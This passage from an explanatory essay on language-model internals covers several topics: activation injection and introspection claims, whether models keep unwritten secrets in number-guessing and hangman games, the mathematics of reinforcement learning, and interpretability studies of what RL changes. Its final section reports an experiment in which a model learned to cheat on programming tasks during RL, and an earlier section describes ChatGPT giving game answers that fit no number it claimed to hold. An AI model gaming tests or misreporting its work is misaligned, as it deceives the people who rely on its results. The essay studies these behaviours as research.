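That account fits Lindsey's 20% figure, where the injection stayed on throughout. It fits the nine-concept test less well, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had already removed the vector, and a general alarm wouldn't identify one concept in a shuffled list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the test shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognizes them. A leftover trace of "truth" in the cache could make the model more likely to choose the matching item without representing that it had been thinking about truth. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and claim only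 that the model's processing can report an injection, not that it monitors its own thoughts.

They also cite a study by Shashwat Singh and colleagues, who found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. This weakens the case for calling the ability introspection. The narrower conclusion, that altered activations at earlier tokens can change a later answer when the words stay the same, is unaffected because it requires only that the alterations persist.

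### Why this doesn't refute the formula

In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, the same tokens led to a 0.8% probability of "yes" in one run and 39.9% in the other. The results differed because the researchers had added something to the model's computation, which gave the one-token function g_θ(xₜ, cache) a different cache. This doesn't contradict the claim that the tokens determine the output, because that claim is about f_θ, the model's own computation without the addition.

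Rebuilding the cache from the text would have erased the injection, as it would any edit to a cache. The result would have been 0.8%, the same as for a cache built from that text without an injection.

Cached states have causal effects of their own, though in normal operation the tokens determine those states. The experiments show that later computation can read information from the cache that isn't in the text, but not that the cache ever contains such information without someone altering it.

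### Think of a number

Anyone can test for unwritten states without access to a model's activations by asking a chatbot to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and then asking questions about the number.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, did this with 17 models from 2024 and 2025. The conversation included a ready-made reply in which the model said it had thought of a number. The researchers then asked whether the number was 1, and in separate runs whether it was 2, and so on up to 10, with 200 runs for each. If a model has settled on one number and answers honestly, then

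P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

whatever the number is and however often the model picks it. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. They said no to nearly everything, perhaps because any single guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong.

A sum near 1 doesn't prove that the model chose a number, either. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 for the range 1 to 10, mostly from yes answers to 7. But its sum was 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the result for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence.

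Huang and colleagues' other experiments are harder to interpret. In one, a model had to pick an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing that object with others. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. When the researchers told it the object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 79%, so most of these failures had some cause other than forgetting.

In another test, the model had to think of four numbers and rearrange them in a series of steps, as in a magic trick. If it made no mistakes, the last remaining number would match one set aside earlier. Models that answered directly succeeded in 0% to 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, always succeeded. Answering directly may also have been harder because a model can chain only a limited number of steps without writing.

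### Why an unwritten choice need not be fixed

A model can carry a planned rhyme forward yet fail to remember a number it was told to choose secretly. Shkolnikov (2026) explains why in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. When a user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", the prompt and that reply fix every activation up to that point, so the cache would be the same in each of 100 runs, apart from rounding.

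Suppose the user now asks for the number, and the model outputs "7" in 60 games, "3" in 25 games and "8" in 15 games. The games were identical until the decoder drew the answer, so no game can have contained its own secret number. The differences came entirely from that final draw. A person could privately choose a different number each time, but a model's random draws affect its later computation only through the tokens they select, so a choice that varies between games has to appear in a token.

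This argument doesn't rule out a secret that is the same every time. The activations at "DONE" could represent 7, and the model could read it from there for every later answer. That would be a real unwritten state, although the tokens and weights would determine it. Consistent answers wouldn't prove this, because the model might also compute 7 again for each question. To tell these apart, a researcher could replace the representation of 7 at "DONE" with one of 3 and see whether all the later answers changed to match. In the couplet experiment, a similar edit at the line break did change the rhyme. Persistent activations make a lasting choice possible, but the model also has to form one and use it at later positions.

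### A host without a secret

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) give an example from ordinary use. In November 2026, they played five games with ChatGPT Voice, in which it had to choose a five-digit number with no repeated digits and score their guesses by saying how many digits were correct and in the right place, and how many were correct but misplaced. After every answer, a program worked out which of the 27,216 possible numbers still fitted all the answers so far.

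ChatGPT said at the start of every game that it had chosen a number. In all five games, after four to seven guesses, no number fit all its answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. The researchers guessed that number, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave one that contradicted most of its answers in four of the games, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten. Five games with one product are a small sample.

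Consistent answers wouldn't have proved that there was a number, though. Each turn, a host with no secret could pick a random number that fits its earlier answers and respond to the next guess as if that were the secret. In simulations, such a host never contradicted itself, and players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest host. But this is hard to do without mistakes. A simulated host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

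### Writing the secret where the user can't see it

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that no system restricted to the visible conversation can play this kind of game properly. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses the letter J. J appears only in "jazz", but the system's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same whichever word is secret. The reply therefore can't be right for both words.

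The theorem is too strong as stated. A host whose weights always led it to "jazz" after the same opening would answer correctly throughout, and the player still wouldn't know the word. The proof does rule out a secret that can differ between games with identical conversations, which is what people usually expect when they ask someone to pick a word.

To test models in practice, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game of hangman after four turns and continued it in several separate copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five candidates that included the one the model had revealed. The model passed if it said yes only to that word. They ran 50 games for each of four open models:

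| What the model could see | Passed in hangman |
|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2% to 12% |
| Its hidden reasoning from earlier turns as well | 82% to 98% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76% to 100% |

Some models failed by denying every candidate, including the word they had just revealed in another copy. Others said yes to several.

The private note usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full hidden reasoning. Results were less consistent in a harder game, in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. One model passed only 16% of those games even with its hidden reasoning, and it often revealed the illness.

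Many chat services discard a model's hidden reasoning after each answer, although some newer ones keep it. If a service keeps it, the model can play hangman by writing the secret word in its reasoning. The user can't see those tokens, but they are part of the context, so a new server could use them to rebuild the cache, including the information about the secret word.

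## What does reinforcement learning change?

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model's weights but not the form of the function it computes. With new weights θ′, the model still computes f_θ′(x₁, …, xₜ), a next-token distribution given the tokens so far, and a server can still rebuild its cache from the text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches the model to estimate how existing text continues. RL then adjusts the model's probabilities so that its own answers earn more reward.

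### Two objectives

In RL, the model receives a prompt x and writes a whole answer y. A person, another model or a program then gives the answer a reward r(x, y), such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call the model's distribution over answers a policy, π, because it gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the actions are tokens and the situation is the context, so π(y|x) is the product of the next-token probabilities of the tokens in y.

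| | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tokens | Existing text | Answers sampled from the model |
| Quantity to maximize | Average of ln p_θ(text) over the texts in the corpus | Average of r(x, y) over prompts x and answers y drawn from π_θ |
| Push on each token's probability | Always up | Up or down, depending on the reward |
| Best possible result | The true conditional probabilities | Only answers with the highest reward |

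The two training loops look much alike. The blogger McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, writes both in a few lines of code. Each loop goes through a sequence and changes the probability of every token given the tokens before it. In the RL loop, the change for one sampled answer is proportional to

[r(x, y) − b] × ∇ [ln π(y₁|x) + ln π(y₂|x, y₁) + …]

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the weights and b is a baseline. Most of the experiments below used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which b is the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. If two of eight answers are right, b is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before some rescaling. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

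In pretraining, every next token comes from the training text, while in RL the model samples its own tokens. The reward depends on everything that follows a token, so RL can make a token more likely because of what it leads to. McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One learns from grandmasters' games and predicts the move a grandmaster would make. The other has explored every possible game and plays the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

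One forum participant reported that when GPT-4, which had been through RL, was asked for a poem that doesn't rhyme, it would begin without rhymes and then drift back to them. The participant said that an older model with only pretraining would finish the poem and start on some other kind of text. This is an anecdote, and the models differed in many other ways, but it fits the distinction between steering towards a complete response that will be rated well and continuing a text in a likely way.

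### The best policy when change has a price

Many RL methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one, and β sets its price. To find the best policy, define

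π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β·ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the formula for J leaves

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π\*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the best policy is π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

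Suppose the base model gives the right answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.9, and the rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the right answer's 0.1 by exp(2) = 7.39 and leaves the wrong answer's 0.9 unchanged. The right answer's new probability is 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.9), or about 0.45.

| β | Multiplier for the right answer | Its probability at the optimum |
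|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

At β = 0.5, a policy that always gave the right answer would score −0.15, which is a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.15. The unchanged base model scores 0.1, and the optimal policy scores 0.25. The formula multiplies the probabilities of all wrong answers by the same number, so their ratios to one another stay the same. An answer with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

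The formula for whole answers also determines the probability of each token. A token's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the base model might continue from it. In the example, suppose the base model begins with "First" 20% of the time, after which 40% of its answers are right, and with "The" 80% of the time, after which only 2.5% are right, so that 10% are still right overall. At β = 0.25, the probability of "First" rises from 20% to 71%. It rises because answers that begin with "First" are more often right, not because new text gave evidence that "First" is a more common opening than the base model estimated.

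### Is the trained model still predicting?

The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. For β = 0.5, this likelihood corresponds to a judge who accepts every right answer and accepts wrong ones with probability exp(−2), or 13.5%. Of all the base model's answers, 10% are right and accepted, and 0.9 × 13.5% = 12.2% are wrong and accepted. Right answers therefore make up 45% of accepted answers, the same share as under the optimal policy. On this reading, the trained model predicts what the base model would have written, given that the judge accepted it.

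This description makes the word "prediction" much less informative, because it fits any policy π that gives positive probability to the same answers as π₀. For any such policy, the reward r = β·ln(π/π₀) makes π the optimum. A model trained to flatter its users, or to lose at chess, would therefore also count as predicting accepted answers.

A prediction about text can also be checked against text. If a base model gives a continuation 90% and it turns up half the time, anyone with enough documents can measure the error. There are no documents to check the 45% against, and lowering β to 0.25 raises it to 86% without any new evidence about how text continues. The Bayesian reading is mathematically sound and usefully describes the optimum as a reweighting of what the base model might write, but "policy" is a more accurate name for the result. The result is not "next-token statistics" in either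 sense, surface counts or true conditional probabilities.

In practice, training may not reach the optimum. If it did, the ratio between the trained and the base model's probabilities would reveal the reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used this ratio to choose among four candidates for each next step of a mathematical solution. Accuracy averaged 63.5% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. Either the models were far from the optimum, or the ratio is a poor guide to the value of an unfinished answer.

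### Success where next-token training fails

Reweighting can have large effects. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025), the task was to multiply 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, which amounts to finding whether the number of −1s is odd or even (their parity). A quarter of the training examples gave the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the final answer.

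Transformers trained from scratch on these examples learned the long method and used it in a quarter of their sampled answers, always correctly. In the other three quarters they guessed and were right half the time, so their overall accuracy was 62.5%. With greedy decoding, accuracy stayed at chance (50%) even after more than ten million examples, because after the first token, stopping had a probability of 0.6 and continuing 0.4, so the decoder always stopped.

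RL then raised greedy accuracy to 100% after a small number of further examples, and the answers grew from 1 number to 50. The simplest of the methods tested keeps only the correct answers and trains on those. If p is the share of long answers before a round of this, the share afterwards is

p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p/(1 + p)

because every long answer survives and half the short ones do. Starting at 0.25, the share goes to 0.40, 0.57 and 0.73. Greedy decoding starts to give long answers once the share passes one third, so in this idealized calculation a single round is enough. For a simplified model made of linear predictors, Tsilivis and colleagues prove both that next-token training leaves greedy decoding at chance below that threshold and that RL gets past it quickly.

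In the experiment, RL did better than next-token training on the same data, but the model was already using the long method a quarter of the time before RL began. When three quarters of the examples were long, next-token training alone was enough. RL also needs some existing use of the method to reinforce. In a harder version of the experiment, with seven-digit multiplication and worked steps in only a tenth of the examples, the model had not learned the long method during next-token training, and RL could not make up for that.

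Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included worked solutions. RL quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned only on problems with worked solutions, then raised it further. By the end, its solutions no longer resembled those in the fine-tuning data. They suspect that the further improvement drew on pretraining.

### Ten features and a pair of tags

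In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. They trained one sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, on activations from all 13 checkpoints so that each feature would keep the same meaning throughout.

Most of the change was in about ten features near the end of the network. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of a new step. Those that grew weaker responded to the people, objects and units in a problem, and to connecting text.

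The reward required a correct answer inside a special pair of tags or a box. To separate the two requirements, the researchers scored each model three ways. They also added the strengthened features to the activations of the model as it was before RL:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
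| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues summarize this as recovering around 80% of RL's gain. In their figures, the steered model does slightly better than the RL-trained one, though the margins of error overlap. But the gain is mostly in formatting. Correct answers in any format rose by only about three percentage points, so steering reproduced RL's effect on format much more clearly than any effect on mathematical ability.

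Another 2,000 training steps had a larger effect, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also looked at 29 problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong with greedy decoding before RL and right afterwards. Before RL, the model had solved each of these problems at least once in 64 attempts, and about a quarter of its attempts were right.

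Another result suggests that steering can't fully stand in for RL. The RL-trained model needs a particular set of features for arithmetic. Switching them off cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off formatting features had almost no effect. Holding the same arithmetic features at a high level in the base model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through RL. These features stay active throughout a solution in the RL-trained model but fade in the base model. RL changed something that keeps them active, and adding a fixed vector doesn't reproduce that change. The causal tests gave clear results for the model with 1.5 billion weights but were inconclusive for those with 3 and 7 billion.

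### Learning noughts and crosses

Formatting can't explain the improvement that Nagar and Tan reported in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (October 2026). They used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe. Before RL, the models found the best move in 0.4% to 8% of positions, even when the software forced them to use the required format. Afterwards they found it in 27% to 76%.

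The researchers then trained probes on the activations of the best model before and after RL. A score of 1 means a probe separates the cases perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. The probes for whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the board was legal scored 1 both before and after RL. The probes for the strategic situation, such as a threat that the player must block, and for the symmetry of the board scored below 1 before RL, so they could have improved, but their scores changed by 0.005 or less.

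RL did change how the information was arranged. At layer 12 of 28, the base model's activations grouped mainly by whose turn it was. After RL, they grouped mainly by the stage of the game. By the researchers' measure of separation, the turn became 17 times less prominent and the stage 8.5 times more prominent. They conclude that RL only changed which of these concepts dominate, and neither added nor removed information about them.

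However, the model apparently doesn't select its move at the reorganized layer. In 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, the researchers replaced the activation for one board with that for the other. At layer 25, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 when they replaced nothing. At layers 13, 17 and 21, the replacement had no effect. The probes therefore leave the improvement largely unexplained. The models already had the information before RL but played badly, so RL must have changed how later computation uses it, which probes don't measure.

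The result is also limited, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge, to the concepts they tested and to activations at the last token of the prompt. If the trained model works out its move while writing its reasoning, the relevant computation happens after the point they measured.

### A small change to the weights

Another way to ask how much RL changes is to compare the weights directly. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the weights of base models from those of their RL-trained versions, in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They broke each matrix of differences, ΔW, into a sum of simple pieces:

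ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the largest piece first. Each piece does one thing. Given an activation h, the first adds σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ to the output, so it checks how far h points along v₁ and adds that much of u₁. The researchers kept only this first piece for each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole difference, and added it to the base model. On reasoning tests, the result scored on average 99% as high as the fully trained model.

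The paper's abstract describes this as over 99% of the *gain*, but the measure is a ratio of accuracies. If RL raised a model from 70% to 80%, a score of 99% would mean an accuracy of 79.2%, which is 92% of the gain. The base model would already score 87.5% on this measure. The finding is still striking when compared with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example answers. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much, and reproducing its effects took many more pieces.

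A small change to the weights is consistent with the view that RL mostly adjusts existing abilities, but doesn't prove it. A large model has hundreds of weight matrices, and adding one new detector and response to each could in principle produce a new procedure. In the parity experiment, a small shift in one decision, whether to stop after the first token, made the difference between chance and perfect accuracy.

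### Does RL build anything new?

Some studies compare circuits, the sets of components that matter for a task. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) looks for attention heads that belong to the circuit in a post-trained Qwen model but not in its baseline, then switches them off to see whether performance drops. It concludes that post-training reshapes the network by strengthening specific heads. But the baseline has those heads too, so a head that is new to the circuit may already have been doing something similar more weakly.

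*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares how RL and supervised fine-tuning change a model's circuit for a task. The base model's circuit had 297 heads. After RL, the circuit was almost the same size and kept about 68% of those heads, while after supervised fine-tuning it kept 52%. Because the circuits contain about half of all the heads in the model, a random selection of the same size would keep 51% for RL and 46% for fine-tuning. RL therefore clearly preserved some of the original circuit, while fine-tuning preserved little more than a random selection would.

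The evidence also differs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers instead of having the model generate its own. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that one group found RL made activations stronger and spread them over more connections, while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects, and that another group found DPO led a model to bypass an ability that remained intact.

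The strongest evidence that RL can produce something new comes from an experiment whose pretraining data was fully known. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule shortens "ae" to "c", and another shortens "bc" to "a". The pretraining examples applied one rule at a time. In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeds that limit.

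The RL-trained model learned to combine rules. It would rewrite "bae" directly as "a", or shorten two separate parts of a string in one step. Steps that merge a sequence of rules, like the one from "bae" to "a", began to increase about 5,000 iterations into training and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Steps that shorten separate parts at once emerged later. By the end, most of the merged sequences the model wrote were ones it had used earlier in training. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, such problems became solvable within 16 attempts.

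The usual argument for the selection view, which Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute to Yang Yue and co-workers, is that RL often improves a model's first few attempts without extending what it can solve in a great many. Here, RL did extend what the model could solve in a great many attempts. This could happen even if RL only reweights what the model samples. Suppose a hard problem needs four shortcuts and the base model takes each with probability 5%. It will solve the problem about once in 160,000 attempts, so training on that problem would almost never produce a reward. But it will solve an easier problem that needs only one shortcut once in 20 attempts, which is often enough for RL to reinforce that shortcut. If training on easy problems raises the probability of each shortcut to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem about 66% of the time.

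The formula for π\* leaves this out because it treats every prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others.

RL worked better than rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to copy every step in those attempts, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also makes steps less likely when they are more common in failures, so the RL-trained model took far fewer invalid shortcuts. In a test on Qwen3-4B, which had ordinary pretraining, GRPO likewise taught the model to simplify logical circuits in compressed steps that the starting model rarely produced even in 1,024 attempts.

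Abdulsalam and colleagues classified the written steps and did not examine activations. A reliable new procedure in the output must depend on some change inside the model, but nobody has yet identified the circuit that carries it out. Together with the 29 mathematics problems that Qwen could already solve, their results suggest that the balance between selection and construction depends on the task and the length of training. Short training on material that pretraining covered well mostly selects procedures the base model already has, while long training on problems that reward new combinations can build procedures that the base model almost never completes.

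### Signals of expected reward

In RL theory, the value of a situation is the expected future reward under the policy. Since RL favors tokens that lead to reward, a trained model might well represent value, but it doesn't have to, because the formula for π\* depends only on how the options compare. If every possible next token led to success equally often, the best policy would be the same whether the success rate was 10% or 90%.

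Xu and colleagues looked for a representation of value in RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights. They trained a probe to predict whether the model would solve a problem, then kept only the entries of the residual stream that the probe relied on most. Fewer than 1% of the entries were enough to make the prediction, and the researchers call these "value neurons". When they set the top 1% to zero in a single layer of the 7-billion-weight model, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Setting random entries to zero made almost no difference. Recall of facts was largely unaffected in the layer they tested. They also found "dopamine neurons", which track surprises. The activation of one rose when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

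These results don't show that RL created the signals. Xu and colleagues also found value neurons in several ordinary chatbots, and their main experiments include no comparison with a base model. Two models trained from the same base in different RL runs had value neurons in overlapping places, which is consistent with both inheriting them. The researchers also warn that the neurons may overlap with entries that have unusually large values, and removing those entries could do damage for other reasons. When used to make predictions before the model starts to answer, the neurons scored 0.67 on average, where 0.5 is chance, but question length alone scored 0.62.

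Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a related direction in Qwen3-8B without doing any RL training themselves. They wrote conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden requirement for rewriting a paragraph, and compared activations just before and just after it met the requirement. The direction they found also distinguished correct from faulty code, and in mathematics problems, readings along it fell just before the model went back to correct itself. The model corrected itself less when they pushed its activations up along the direction, and more when they pushed them down.

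Training can change what a model represents as valuable. After DPO had taught models to prefer a particular word, that word ranked highest along the direction in 36% of trials, up from 21%. Using the word in a program also made the models write fewer comments, as pushing the activations upwards had. Some other patterns, such as low value for politically sensitive questions, were absent in the base model. But Jiang and colleagues did not test whether pretraining or post-training had produced the direction itself. They cite a study by Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, which found that RL "recruits" a similar direction. The word "recruits" suggests that the direction existed before RL.

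Expected reward can at least be read from a model during RL. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a training method that estimates the baseline b from the model's own activations, where other methods need a separate network or many more sampled answers. This shows that the signal can be used in training, but not that the model uses it when choosing a token.

### The Assistant's reactions

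The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation disposes a model to say, shows a more qualitative change. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model with the same model after all of its post-training. In one prompt, a user mentions taking Tylenol, 1,000 milligrams in one version and 8,000 in the other, and adds that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading that sentence, the lens gave "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. In the base model, it gave words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

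Both models write similar replies to such messages, but the base model tends to form the reaction only once the reply begins. During pretraining, the model needs its activations to predict the user's next word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training frees those activations for preparing the reply.

The finished model also represents judgements about its own output. When the researchers made it choose an option that it had earlier ranked lower, the lens showed "BUT" right after the choice, although the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When they told it not to think about something while copying a sentence, the lens showed words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials, compared with 17% for the base model, although both models copied the same text. These words may be a reaction to the instruction itself rather than to a failure to follow it.

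That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to RL, because post-training includes other methods. A second experiment separates the effect of RL, at least for one kind of content. Its model first underwent supervised fine-tuning on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then RL on programming, during which it learned to cheat, and finally RL from human feedback to make it safer. The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the lens at the start of the reply. These words were almost absent in a comparison model trained without the documents or the RL, but were already common after fine-tuning on the documents, before any RL. RL on programming made them more common, and RL from human feedback reduced them without removing them.
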